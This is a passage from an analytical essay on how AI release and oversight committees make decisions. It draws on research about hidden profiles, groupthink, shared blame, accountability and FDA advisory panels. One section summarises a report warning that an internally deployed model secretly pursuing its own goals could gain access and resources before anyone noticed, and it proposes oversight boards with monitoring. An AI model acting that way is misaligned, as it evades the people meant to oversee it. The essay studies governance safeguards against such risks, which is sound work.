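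In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied how publishing discussions affected the US central bank's interest-rate committee. Members learned in 1993 that the bank had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the bank agreed to publish them after five years. The economists compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Under the new policy, newcomers came better prepared and used more data, but they also conformed more and took less part in the back-and-forth over policy. The benefit seemed to outweigh the harm, judging by how far other members later took up what newcomers had said.

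A release committee might face a similar trade-off, although its members would probably worry more about the chief executive reading the transcript than about the public reading it. Urfalino and Costa discuss the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's view that voting should generally be open, so that voters answer to public opinion, except when openness puts them at the mercy of particular interests. Employees voting in front of their boss fit that exception well. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because otherwise the boss can ask people how they voted.

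A company could give the chief executive the vote tally and the written reasons, and send the members' names only to the board's safety committee. On a panel of five, the chief executive might still work out who wrote what, since a virologist's objection about a virus is easy to recognise.

### Talking about what everyone already knows

A committee can also fail when its members are honest, unafraid and vote simultaneously. Suppose three reviewers all know the same three reassuring findings about a model, and each has also found two problems that the others don't know about. Each reviewer counts three points for release and two against. Together they know of six problems and only three reassuring findings, but they will discover this only if they discuss the problems each has found.

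Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In the classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students had to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. All three had four bad points.

In some groups, every student read all the information, and 83% of those groups chose A. In the others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. The four students in each group still had all the information between them, and the researchers had warned them that other members might know different things, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

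Discussion made the students' choices slightly worse. In the version that made B look best to most students, support for A fell from 25% before the meeting to 20% afterward, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Of the 38 groups with scattered information, seven chose A, and each of those seven included at least two people who had preferred A before the meeting.

Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone knows partly because more people can bring them up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a group of four will bring up a fact that all of them know 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows 30% of the time. With eight members, the chance of hearing the shared fact rises to 94%, while the chance of hearing the unshared one stays at 30%. People also prefer to mention facts that support the option they already like. Repetition may make the familiar arguments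 seem stronger, a problem that *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* examines.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. The meta-analysis also found that groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large difference. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision, so another hour spent on findings that every member has read would add little.

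These figures don't show how often real committees fail, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones favored the wrong choice. On a release committee, the shared report will often favor the right one. The danger is greatest when each specialist has one small worry that didn't seem important enough to put in the report.

Disagreement helps a group find these facts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. When information was scattered, the groups' success depended heavily on what the members had thought before they met:

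| Members' views before the meeting | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 62% |

The middle row is the most interesting because nobody in those groups started with the right answer. Disagreement led members to bring up more facts and repeat them more often, and groups that disagreed talked for about 70% longer. In one like-minded group, members told one another which candidate they liked, saw that they agreed, and finished without mentioning any facts. But disagreement doesn't always help: Stasser and Titus had expected it to do so in their experiment too, and it didn't.

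### Groupthink

The best-known account of conformity in committees is the psychologist Irving Janis's 1972 theory of groupthink. Janis studied American foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that close-knit groups can come to value agreement more than realistically assessing the alternatives, especially if they are isolated, under stress and working for a leader who pushes a preferred plan. Members then keep their doubts to themselves and pressure anyone who voices them.

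Later tests of Janis's theory gave mixed results, although much of what it describes resembles a company before a big launch. James Esser's 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found more support in case studies than in laboratory experiments. The experiments didn't consistently show that close-knit groups make worse decisions, but they gave better support to Janis's warning about leaders who promote their own view.

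Case studies also have a built-in weakness, according to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, because researchers usually know how a group's decision turned out before they rate how much its members disagreed. If they believe that too little dissent leads to bad decisions, they may see less dissent in groups whose decisions failed.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity helps. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups tried to solve a fictional crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when important clues were split among members. Chan and Markou found that FDA panels whose members had met more often discussed more varied information. Newham and Midjord estimated that 38% of regular panel members took earlier votes into account, compared with 55% of temporary ones. In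 *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022) found that experienced members were among those more likely to vote against the majority.

Confident people may stay on panels longer, so experience may not be the cause. Still, a company worried about groupthink would do better to look at how the leader behaves than to break up a committee just because its members get on well.

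### When the executive who wants to launch picks the reviewers

An executive who chooses a committee's members and decides whose terms to renew can make it compliant without pressuring anyone. OpenAI's leadership has both powers over its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

In a hypothetical company, half of the potential reviewers are like those in the cascade example, and the other half are more lenient, objecting to 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. The company makes four release decisions a year, and the executive renews only members who raised no objection that year. About 32% of the stricter reviewers would be renewed after the first year, compared with 70% of the lenient ones. After two years, 83% of the remaining members would be lenient. This could happen even if the executive sincerely believed that the members who were dropped were being difficult.

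The effect on decisions would be large. If two objections block a launch, a panel of five stricter reviewers would release 3% of unsafe models, while five lenient ones would release 34%. Real executives are unlikely to be this ruthless, but a mild preference for agreeable colleagues would have the same effect more slowly.

An executive who picks a sympathetic chair may be able to steer the committee without picking any other members, because the chair can speak first, decide which concerns get time and declare that the group has agreed.

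One proposed answer is a separate body. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) focus on models that a company's own staff use. They argue that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that these systems may do much of the company's research while outsiders know nothing about them. One of their fears is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could gain access and resources before anyone noticed.

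One report recommends that companies set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety policy and its rules on which staff may use the model and for what. They would use both technical monitoring and human review. The report also recommends sharing critical safety information with selected staff and government agencies, which would make it harder for a company to ignore its board without outsiders knowing.

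*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers five choices that a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it needs. The paper lists options for each choice instead of prescribing a single design.

These design choices depend on one another. A board's binding powers mean little if the chief executive can replace its members. If members are secure in their posts but have no staff, they have to rely on what the company tells them. An independent, well-staffed board that can only give advice may still be useful if it can publish that advice.

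The most serious objection to such boards is that independent people may know less. The FDA has long faced this problem. According to Urfalino and Costa, the agency believes that the most competent experts are also the most likely to have worked with drug companies, so it allows some of them to serve despite a conflict of interest. In 2005, a panel narrowly backed Vioxx and a similar painkiller, and critics were furious when it emerged that 10 of its 32 members had ties to the industry. Yet Chan and Markou found that panels with larger financial conflicts discussed more varied information, perhaps because the members with conflicts knew the field well. In AI, the overlap between expertise and conflicts of interest may be even greater, since many of the people who best understand a new model helped to build it.

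A company can use experts' knowledge without giving them a vote. Engineers who built the model could present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the committee decides.

Outside boards can also lose their independence over time. Their members may depend on the company for fees, information and invitations to return, and after a few years they may start to feel responsible for meeting its launch schedule. A fixed term that the company can't renew or cut short would remove one source of pressure, but the board would also lose experienced members, who seem to conform less. A smaller change would be to let the board's safety committee choose the chair, though the chief executive could still suggest candidates.

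Delay is a stronger objection for internal use than for public launches. A company may give its staff new versions of a model much more often than it releases one to the public, and a part-time board can't examine them all. This is a good reason to combine a full-time team with a board, as Stix and colleagues suggest. The board could set conditions in advance and review only the cases that the team refers to it or that exceed an agreed danger level.

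### Which remedies work?

Asking members to write down their judgments before they meet takes little effort and prevents cascades, because nobody can copy a vote they haven't heard. But groups can still choose wrongly if members record only their verdicts. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment all recorded their preferences privately before the discussion, and most groups whose information was scattered among members still chose the wrong candidate. Members should therefore also list the evidence behind their verdicts, particularly anything they think others may not have seen, and everyone should read these lists before the meeting.

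Simultaneous voting has the best field evidence, which comes from the FDA. It also takes almost no extra effort, so a committee that votes has little reason to have members vote in turn. A company would still have to stop members from announcing their votes during the discussion. Chan and Markou sum up the principle as "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". The method is less useful where a chair makes the final decision, as on the SAG, unless the chair has to record the votes and explain any departure from them.

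The evidence for having the leader speak last is mostly indirect. The practice fits with the laboratory findings on leaders who promote their own view, and in the cascade example it removes the worst case, in which a chair who always approves speaks first. It won't help much if everybody already knows what the leader wants, for example because the chief executive has promised investors a model by a certain date.

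Many organisations instead appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere disagreement with three versions of this role. Participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. Sincere disagreement improved the quantity and quality of people's solutions more than any of the three.

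Better arguments don't seem to explain the difference between sincere and assigned dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants read other members' views on a compensation case, all written in advance by the researchers. The dissenter's arguments were identical whether they were sincere or part of an assigned role. In an earlier study that Nemeth and colleagues mention, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview on this research, adds that one sincere challenger makes it easier for others to speak up, even if the challenger is wrong.

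An assigned critic can still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found devil's advocates improve group decisions, though some of the benefit may come from the structure that devil's advocates bring to meetings. In Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues' *Information sampling and group decision making*, groups that used a formal advocacy procedure discussed more shared and more unshared information than groups that talked freely.

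A company can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can look for people who already doubt that a model should be released. Before a launch meeting, the chair could privately ask a dozen qualified staff what they think and make sure at least one doubter has a seat. If all twelve favour release, the chair could invite an outside tester who has criticised the company before. Either person would need to be confident that objecting wouldn't jeopardise their next promotion or contract.

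## Does sharing the decision make people readier to approve?

Sharing a decision can make people readier to approve something harmful, most clearly when they expect it to happen whatever they do. The effect in experiments is moderate and depends on the voting rule and on who gets the blame. If people get into trouble for objecting to a launch, sharing responsibility could instead make them readier to stop one.

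A committee member may feel less responsible for an outcome than someone deciding alone, be less likely to change it, or be harder to blame for it. These effects don't always occur together. A member of a nine-person panel that publishes its votes rarely changes the result but is easy to blame. If a company instead leaves the decision to one reviewer and keeps that person's name secret, the reviewer is hard to blame despite having full control.

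Each of the three could make a committee member readier to approve a release. Someone who feels less responsible may worry less about a doubtful test result. Someone who expects the launch to go ahead anyway may think an objection would achieve nothing but a quarrel with the boss. And someone who is hard to blame can enjoy the credit for a successful launch without much fear of criticism if it goes badly.

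### When shared blame favours a hold

A reviewer who thought only about her career would set her release threshold at D/(D + H), where D is her penalty for a mistaken hold and H is her penalty for a mistaken release. The table shows what happens to her threshold if she shares the blame equally with two colleagues.

| Blame she shares | Her penalty for a mistaken release | Her penalty for a mistaken hold | Highest risk she would approve |
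|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Only for mistaken releases | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Only for mistaken holds | 9 | 0.33 | 3.6% |

If sharing reduces the blame for a mistaken release and for a mistaken hold by the same proportion, a member's threshold for approval doesn't change, but she has less reason to read the report carefully. On many committees, sharing probably reduces the blame for a mistaken release more, which makes members readier to approve, because everyone approves together but a lone objector stands out. A company could counter this by issuing every hold in the committee's name, without saying who objected.

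Tetlock and Boettger found in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (1994) that people who must answer for a decision also lean more towards the status quo if a change would create victims. The status quo is to hold the model before a launch and to keep it available afterwards, so the same fear of blame could delay both a launch and a withdrawal.

Some psychologists see shared responsibility as a benefit. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, tested the idea that people join groups partly to protect themselves from the consequences of bad outcomes. That protection could help people make decisions they would otherwise avoid. An engineer who would never go alone to tell the chief executive that the company's flagship model is unsafe might go with four colleagues. But sharing responsibility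 can also make it easier for a group to approve a launch, so it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Taking bigger risks together

The classic experiment on shared responsibility and risk is Wallach, Kogan and Bem's *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (1963). The psychologists put 336 Colorado students into groups of three and let them choose the difficulty of exam questions they would answer for money. A correct answer paid 17 cents on a question that 10% of people had failed and $1.50 on one that 90% had failed. Expected winnings were about the same at every level, so choosing a harder question added risk without raising the average payoff.

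Each student first worked alone, choosing difficulty levels for five questions, then chose levels for five more under one of the conditions below. The men started at an average difficulty of about 70%.

| How the men chose the second time | Change in difficulty, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alone again | +2.4 |
| As a group, with each man answering for himself | +5.6 |
| Alone, with one man drawn at random to answer for all three | −1.6 |
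| As a group, with one man drawn at random to answer for all three | +9.4 |
| As a group, with one man the group picked to answer for all three | +12.5 |

The prospect of answering for others made the men more careful when they chose alone but bolder when they had agreed on the level together. Wallach and colleagues argued that a man who failed could console himself that the group had chosen the question, but they inferred this from the choices and didn't ask anyone how responsible he felt. The women took clearly more risk only when the group picked who would answer.

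In Bem, Kogan and Wallach's follow-up study, *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences* (1963), the stakes included physical pain as well as lost money, and groups again became more willing to take risks. But members' later private decisions had shifted in the same direction. Nobody shares responsibility for a private decision, so the discussion had probably changed some people's views of the risk itself. In a later dissertation on the same question, Runyan called the earlier evidence for diffusion of responsibility equivocal.

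These students were also gambling with their own winnings. A release committee takes risks mostly on behalf of other people.

### "It will happen anyway"

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied harm to others by offering people money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy, but the laboratories that had bred them couldn't use them and would normally have gassed them. The experimenters kept alive every mouse that participants chose to save, and participants learned only afterwards what would otherwise have happened to it.

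In a 2017 working paper, Falk and Szech reported that 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone took €10 and let their mouse die. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without talking. Each could take €10, but if anyone in a group did, all eight of its mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and every group lost all its mice.

Most of the extra deaths came from the rule that one member's choice to kill was enough to kill all the group's mice. Even if group members had been only as willing to kill as people deciding alone, a group of eight would have spared its mice just 0.7% of the time. A company should therefore worry more about letting any one of eight people approve a launch than about the group weakening their scruples.

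People's scruples did weaken, however, and they were weaker among those who thought their choice was less likely to matter. In Falk and Szech's model, people take the money if they value it more than the harm multiplied by the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. Among group members, each 10-percentage-point rise in their estimate of that chance went with an 8.4-point fall in the share who took the money. Only one of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else would take the money took it. About 18% of those who thought their choice couldn't matter still refused.

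Participants might have adjusted their beliefs to excuse what they had done. To check, Falk and Szech paid 87 uninvolved people to predict the results of a second, similar experiment. The uninvolved people's beliefs were close to the participants' beliefs.

In that second experiment, each person could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation. In these groups, 58.3% kept the money when everyone chose at once and 72.1% when they chose in turn, although the difference between these two figures could be due to chance. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, almost everyone who chose later kept their €10.

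Participants then unexpectedly faced the same choice again, knowing whether their group had already lost a donation. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the simultaneous groups and 14.2 in the sequential ones, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. This is a bad sign for committees that meet before every launch, because a reviewer whose objection made no difference to one launch may not bother to object to the next.

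### Passing the decision to someone else

An executive can also escape blame by handing the decision to somebody else. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), groups of four divided 20 points. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the second player, who had the same financial interest, choose. One of the other two could then give up a point to deduct up to 7 from the rest.

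First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose the same split, they lost only 1.31, and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, because 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it wasn't. Delegating to a die protected them less, and they lost 2.98 points.

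Yet delegation hardly changed how often people got the fair split. When punishment was possible, the result was fair in 63% of the 32 groups that couldn't delegate and 61% of the 36 that could. With so few groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but in this experiment delegation mainly changed who was punished for an unfair choice.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose observers think a risky launch has a 40% chance of going ahead. The chief executive then hands the decision to a deputy who approves 90% of such launches, and the deputy approves this one. The chief executive raised the probability by 50 points and the deputy by 10, so by this measure the chief executive bears 83% of the responsibility (50 of the 60 points).

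Real observers may be more lenient. In one version of the experiment, the first player could only choose the fair split or delegate, so delegating was the only way to get the unfair one. When the split was unfair, delegators still lost only 1.53 points, while the players they had delegated to lost 2.85. If OpenAI's chief executive delegated a release decision and the launch went badly, the public might well blame the delegate.

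### Will anybody speak up?

Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility most in emergencies. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The overall effect was about a third of a standard deviation. It was weaker in dangerous situations, which people recognise more quickly as real emergencies, and when the bystanders knew one another.

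Colleagues facing an obvious catastrophe should therefore be more likely to act than strangers watching a minor accident. But the danger is rarely obvious before a launch, and may be a single odd test result that several people have already explained away.

A committee can stop more unsafe models than a lone reviewer even if each member feels less responsible for objecting. Suppose a reviewer working alone would object to 70% of unsafe models, and sharing the job with four others reduces this to 50%. If any one of the five can block a launch and their judgments are independent, they will stop 97% of unsafe models. If three objections are needed, they will stop only 50%. Under a majority rule, then, members' reduced willingness to object can cancel the advantage of having more reviewers.

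A group may be less likely to object than a lone reviewer if everyone has seen the same warning and hopes somebody else will raise it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If a harmful release would be ten times as bad for each reviewer as the trouble of objecting, a lone reviewer always objects. When each member of a group faces the same trade-off, the chance that nobody objects is 1% with two reviewers, 5.6% with five and 8.1% with twelve.

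Street fights don't follow that pattern. For *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would step in by about 10%. Release committees may differ, because bystanders can all see a fight and don't need a manager's permission to intervene.

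### From students to executives

Most participants in these experiments were students making one or a few choices, with strangers, for small sums. An executive deciding on a launch may have millions of dollars in shares at stake, and could face lawsuits, an angry board and years of bad press. Larger penalties should give people more reason to avoid blame, both by taking care and by passing the decision to someone else. The laboratory percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for a real company.

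Experience may also change behaviour. When Bartling and Fischbacher had some groups play ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five. This makes it less likely that people shift blame only because they are inexperienced.

*Do the Right Thing* comes closer to corporate life by studying advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The effects of having to answer for a decision differed considerably from those in laboratory studies. Accountability didn't always lead staff to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead encourage them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable.

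### Which kinds of accountability help?

Making people answer for their judgments doesn't reliably improve those judgments. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people had reached their judgments, and entitled to ask for an explanation.

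*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model in which people who know their audience's views and haven't committed themselves take the easier option of adopting a position the audience will accept. Reviewers who report to a chief executive with a publicly announced launch date are in much the same situation.

A company could instead tell reviewers, before they see any test results, that the board's safety committee will question them about their reasoning. At OpenAI, though, reviewers have some idea of what one committee member, Paul Christiano, thinks, because he has published estimates of AI risk.

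Choosing whether to judge people by their reasoning or by their results is harder. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* for intelligence analysts, who also have to judge rare and serious dangers from incomplete evidence. Judging by results can punish people for bad luck and encourage them to manipulate the results. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, some changed the timing of shipments to produce the rise. A release committee rewarded for a year without incidents could achieve one by withholding every model, or by defining "incident" narrowly.

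Judging people by their reasoning is fairer to someone who made a sensible decision and was unlucky, but it can become a ritual of filling in the right forms. Tetlock and Mellers recommend experimenting with mixtures of judging by reasoning and judging by outcomes. They also warn that unless accountability helps people tell real dangers from false alarms, it can only change the mix of errors, as moving the release threshold does.

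### One owner, two signatories or an owner for each risk

A company can make one officer accountable for the whole release decision. That person can't assume someone else will object, and everybody knows whom to question afterwards. But an officer who must sign off on safety without the power to stop a launch is a convenient scapegoat. Colleagues may also stop raising concerns because safety now looks like one person's job.

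Two joint signatories, like Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, can check each other, but each can also use the other as an excuse. Both could in principle be held responsible for the whole outcome, though people may divide the blame between them instead. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the first two players together lost about 5.0 points to punishment when the first chose the unfair split, and 5.3 when he delegated the decision and the second chose it. Adding a second decision-maker therefore mostly divided the same punishment between two people. Separate written reasons from each signatory would at least show what each relied on.

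Splitting responsibility by type of risk lets someone who understands each risk judge it, but may leave nobody assessing the total. If separate owners for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks each accept a 1% chance of serious harm, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is about 3%. If the company's limit is 1%, the model could carry about three times the allowed risk even though each owner stayed within the limit. The owners could also miss a danger that involves more than one of their areas, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's computers to get biological data.

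OpenAI denies a Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper reported that the team's work had gone to senior staff in existing teams, with biological and cyber risk assigned separately. OpenAI told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial.

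In both accounts, different people lead on different risks. TNW's original article raised the concern that no single team still had an overall view. It also gave the case for the change, which is that people can file warnings with a central safety team and then forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may see problems earlier.

In its reply, OpenAI partly addressed the worry by saying that one person, Jain, oversees all three areas. It didn't say whether Jain must judge the combined risk of each launch or only manage the people who judge each part. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could judge the combined risk, but it issues its recommendation in the group's name.

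### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the paper on AI ethics boards discussed earlier, has proposed that AI companies borrow the "three lines of defence" system from other industries. The first line is the teams that build and release the model and manage its risks day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise those teams and challenge their judgments. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board rather than to management. The EU code divides responsibility in a similar way.

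Internal auditors might take the last ten releases and check whether the tests happened before the decision, whether anyone changed a report's conclusions afterwards, and whether the engineers added the safeguards they had promised. They wouldn't normally approve individual launches. Schuett has also suggested that they could give the board a more accurate picture of risk and take reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that auditors would slow things down, that senior managers could gain control of them, and that they would help only if they were good enough to spot weak practices.

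One objection to three lines of defense is that each group can rely on the other two. Engineers may leave a doubtful result for the risk specialists to catch, the specialists may assume that the engineers know their own model, and the board may be reassured by an audit that only checked the paperwork. Sah and Stiglitz's point that reviewers become more lenient when someone else will check their work applies here too.

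The objection is strongest when all three lines answer the same vague question, such as whether the model is safe, and weaker when each has a duty the others can't perform. The head of testing could sign that the required tests are complete, the head of risk could sign an estimate of the remaining danger, and the chief auditor could sign that the records are accurate. If a model then caused harm because nobody had run a required test, the company would know whose signature was wrong.

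## What do approval bodies outside AI show?

Mutual funds, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), NASA and research ethics boards all decide whether something may go ahead, and outsiders can study the results of many of those decisions. Evidence from mutual funds supports the main prediction of theoretical models of committees, that requiring more people to agree leads to fewer mistaken approvals but more mistaken refusals. The other three cases mostly involve problems those models leave out, such as an adviser nobody consults or a warning that never reaches the person in charge.

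### Mutual funds

Testing Sah and Stiglitz's theory requires knowing which projects an organisation rejected and how they would have turned out, but few organisations keep such records. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, avoided this problem by studying American mutual funds, which must report their holdings every quarter. A stock that a fund rejects still has a price, so anyone can check whether rejecting it was a mistake.

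The sample covered 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar used written profiles from Morningstar, an investment research firm, to work out who could approve a purchase. A purchase counted as bad if the stock did worse over the next quarter than the average stock the fund might have bought. A missed opportunity was a stock the fund didn't buy that did better than this average. Because funds differ in size and style, Csaszar compared each with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same stocks. The table gives scores in standard deviations. Zero means the fund did as well as a random portfolio, and a higher score means more or larger errors.

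| Who can approve a purchase | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Bad purchases | Missed opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| A single manager | 324 | 15.3 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Several managers, who must all agree | 233 | 15.9 | 0.10 | −0.12 |

The errors fall in the order the theory predicts. The gaps between the first and last rows remained after Csaszar adjusted for the fund's size, risk and investment style, although funds with a single manager weren't clearly different from those that required agreement. The adjusted figures imply that funds where any manager could buy bought 72–91% more stocks than funds where all had to agree. (The article's text says 30–50%, which doesn't match its own coefficients.)

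These effects are modest but worth having. Csaszar estimated that reducing either error by 0.15 would turn an annual return of 10% into 11.3%. But each row's two errors add up to roughly zero, so no arrangement was better overall than picking stocks at random. The approval rule changed which mistakes the funds made but didn't make them better at telling good stocks from bad ones. That may be peculiar to the stock market, where prices already reflect most of what anyone knows. A release committee with good test results has more information than these funds had, so extra reviewers could make its decisions more accurate overall.

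Nobody assigned the rules at random, and hardly any funds changed theirs, so something else about the funds could explain part of the difference. When a profile named several managers without explaining how they worked, Csaszar also had to assume that they decided jointly.

The approval rule had no measurable effect on decisions to sell, and fund managers told Csaszar that selling was semi-automatic, often triggered by a preset price. An AI company that releases small model updates on a schedule would probably benefit just as little from a strict voting rule that existed only on paper.

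A fund loses as much by buying a stock that loses a dollar as by missing one that would have earned a dollar. It therefore has no strong reason to prefer one decision rule over another, and most funds use the cheapest arrangement, a single manager. An AI company for which a mistaken release is 100 times worse than a mistaken hold has more reason to choose its rule carefully.

### How often does the FDA follow its panels?

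The FDA's advisory panels make recommendations to the agency, which makes the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has a similar role in advising the chief executive, but unlike SAG, the FDA's panels normally vote in public.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 advisory panel meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the panel's advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the panel. The FDA disagreed with the panel more often when the panel was divided.

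*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) gives the counts behind these percentages. The FDA withheld approval from 48 new products that a panel had supported, and approved only eight that a panel had opposed. For products already on sale, by contrast, the FDA failed to take the recommended action within a year after 12 of 27 meetings about safety measures, such as a new warning or a withdrawal.

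So the agency was slow both to let products onto the market and to act against those already there. Both delays fit the preference for the status quo that Tetlock and Boettger found in people who must answer for their decisions. An AI company may therefore need a separate rule for withdrawing a model.

The FDA looks less strict over a longer period. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, followed votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Overall, the agency's actions matched 88% of votes. For new drugs, the direction of the disagreements depended on when Daval and colleagues checked:

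| Type of disagreement | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel in favour, drug not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Panel against, drug approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After a year, the FDA had been stricter than the panel in most disagreements, but by the end it had been more lenient in most of them. (The totals fall slightly because Daval and colleagues dropped votes that a later panel had replaced.) Among drugs that eventually won approval, the typical wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, so a panel's "no" often meant a delay of a year or two.

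Companies may have produced new evidence before many of these late approvals, so those approvals may not have been true overrides. But the FDA seldom asked the panel to review the new evidence. In eight cases a panel voted on the same drug again, and in six of those it changed its vote from no to yes. A few approvals look more like true overrides, such as those of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib. Panels advised the FDA to wait for more trial results on both drugs, and the agency approved them before the results arrived.

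Anyone counting overrides at an AI company would have the same difficulty. If OpenAI launched a model six weeks after the SAG advised against it, the chief executive might have ignored the advice or the engineers might have fixed the problem. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what changed in those six weeks and whether the SAG had seen the changes.

The 88% agreement also does not prove that the panels influence the agency. Daval and colleagues point out that panels may just predict what the agency was going to do, or that the agency may organise a panel to favour the answer it wants. The agency chooses whether to consult a panel, and its drug panels met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021.

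BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA went against the votes of three of its seven advisory panels in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The increase could be chance, since an agency that disagreed 16% of the time would disagree with at least three panels out of seven in about 9% of years. The lack of meetings is harder to explain as chance. In September 2025 a senior FDA official said he was considering abandoning panels for individual drugs, and McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reports that the agency went nine months without one until 30 April 2026.

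Panels are sometimes less cautious than the agencies they advise. In July 2026, an FDA panel backed a melanoma drug that the agency had already rejected twice, despite persistent concerns from agency scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

OpenAI's leadership can decide without consulting its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), just as the FDA can decide without consulting an advisory panel. A rule about when the company must consult its panel could matter more than a rule about how the panel votes. Unlike the FDA, though, an AI company's chief executive is both the applicant and the judge. The FDA collects fees from drug companies but gets no share of a drug's sales or profits.

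### How strict should the FDA be?

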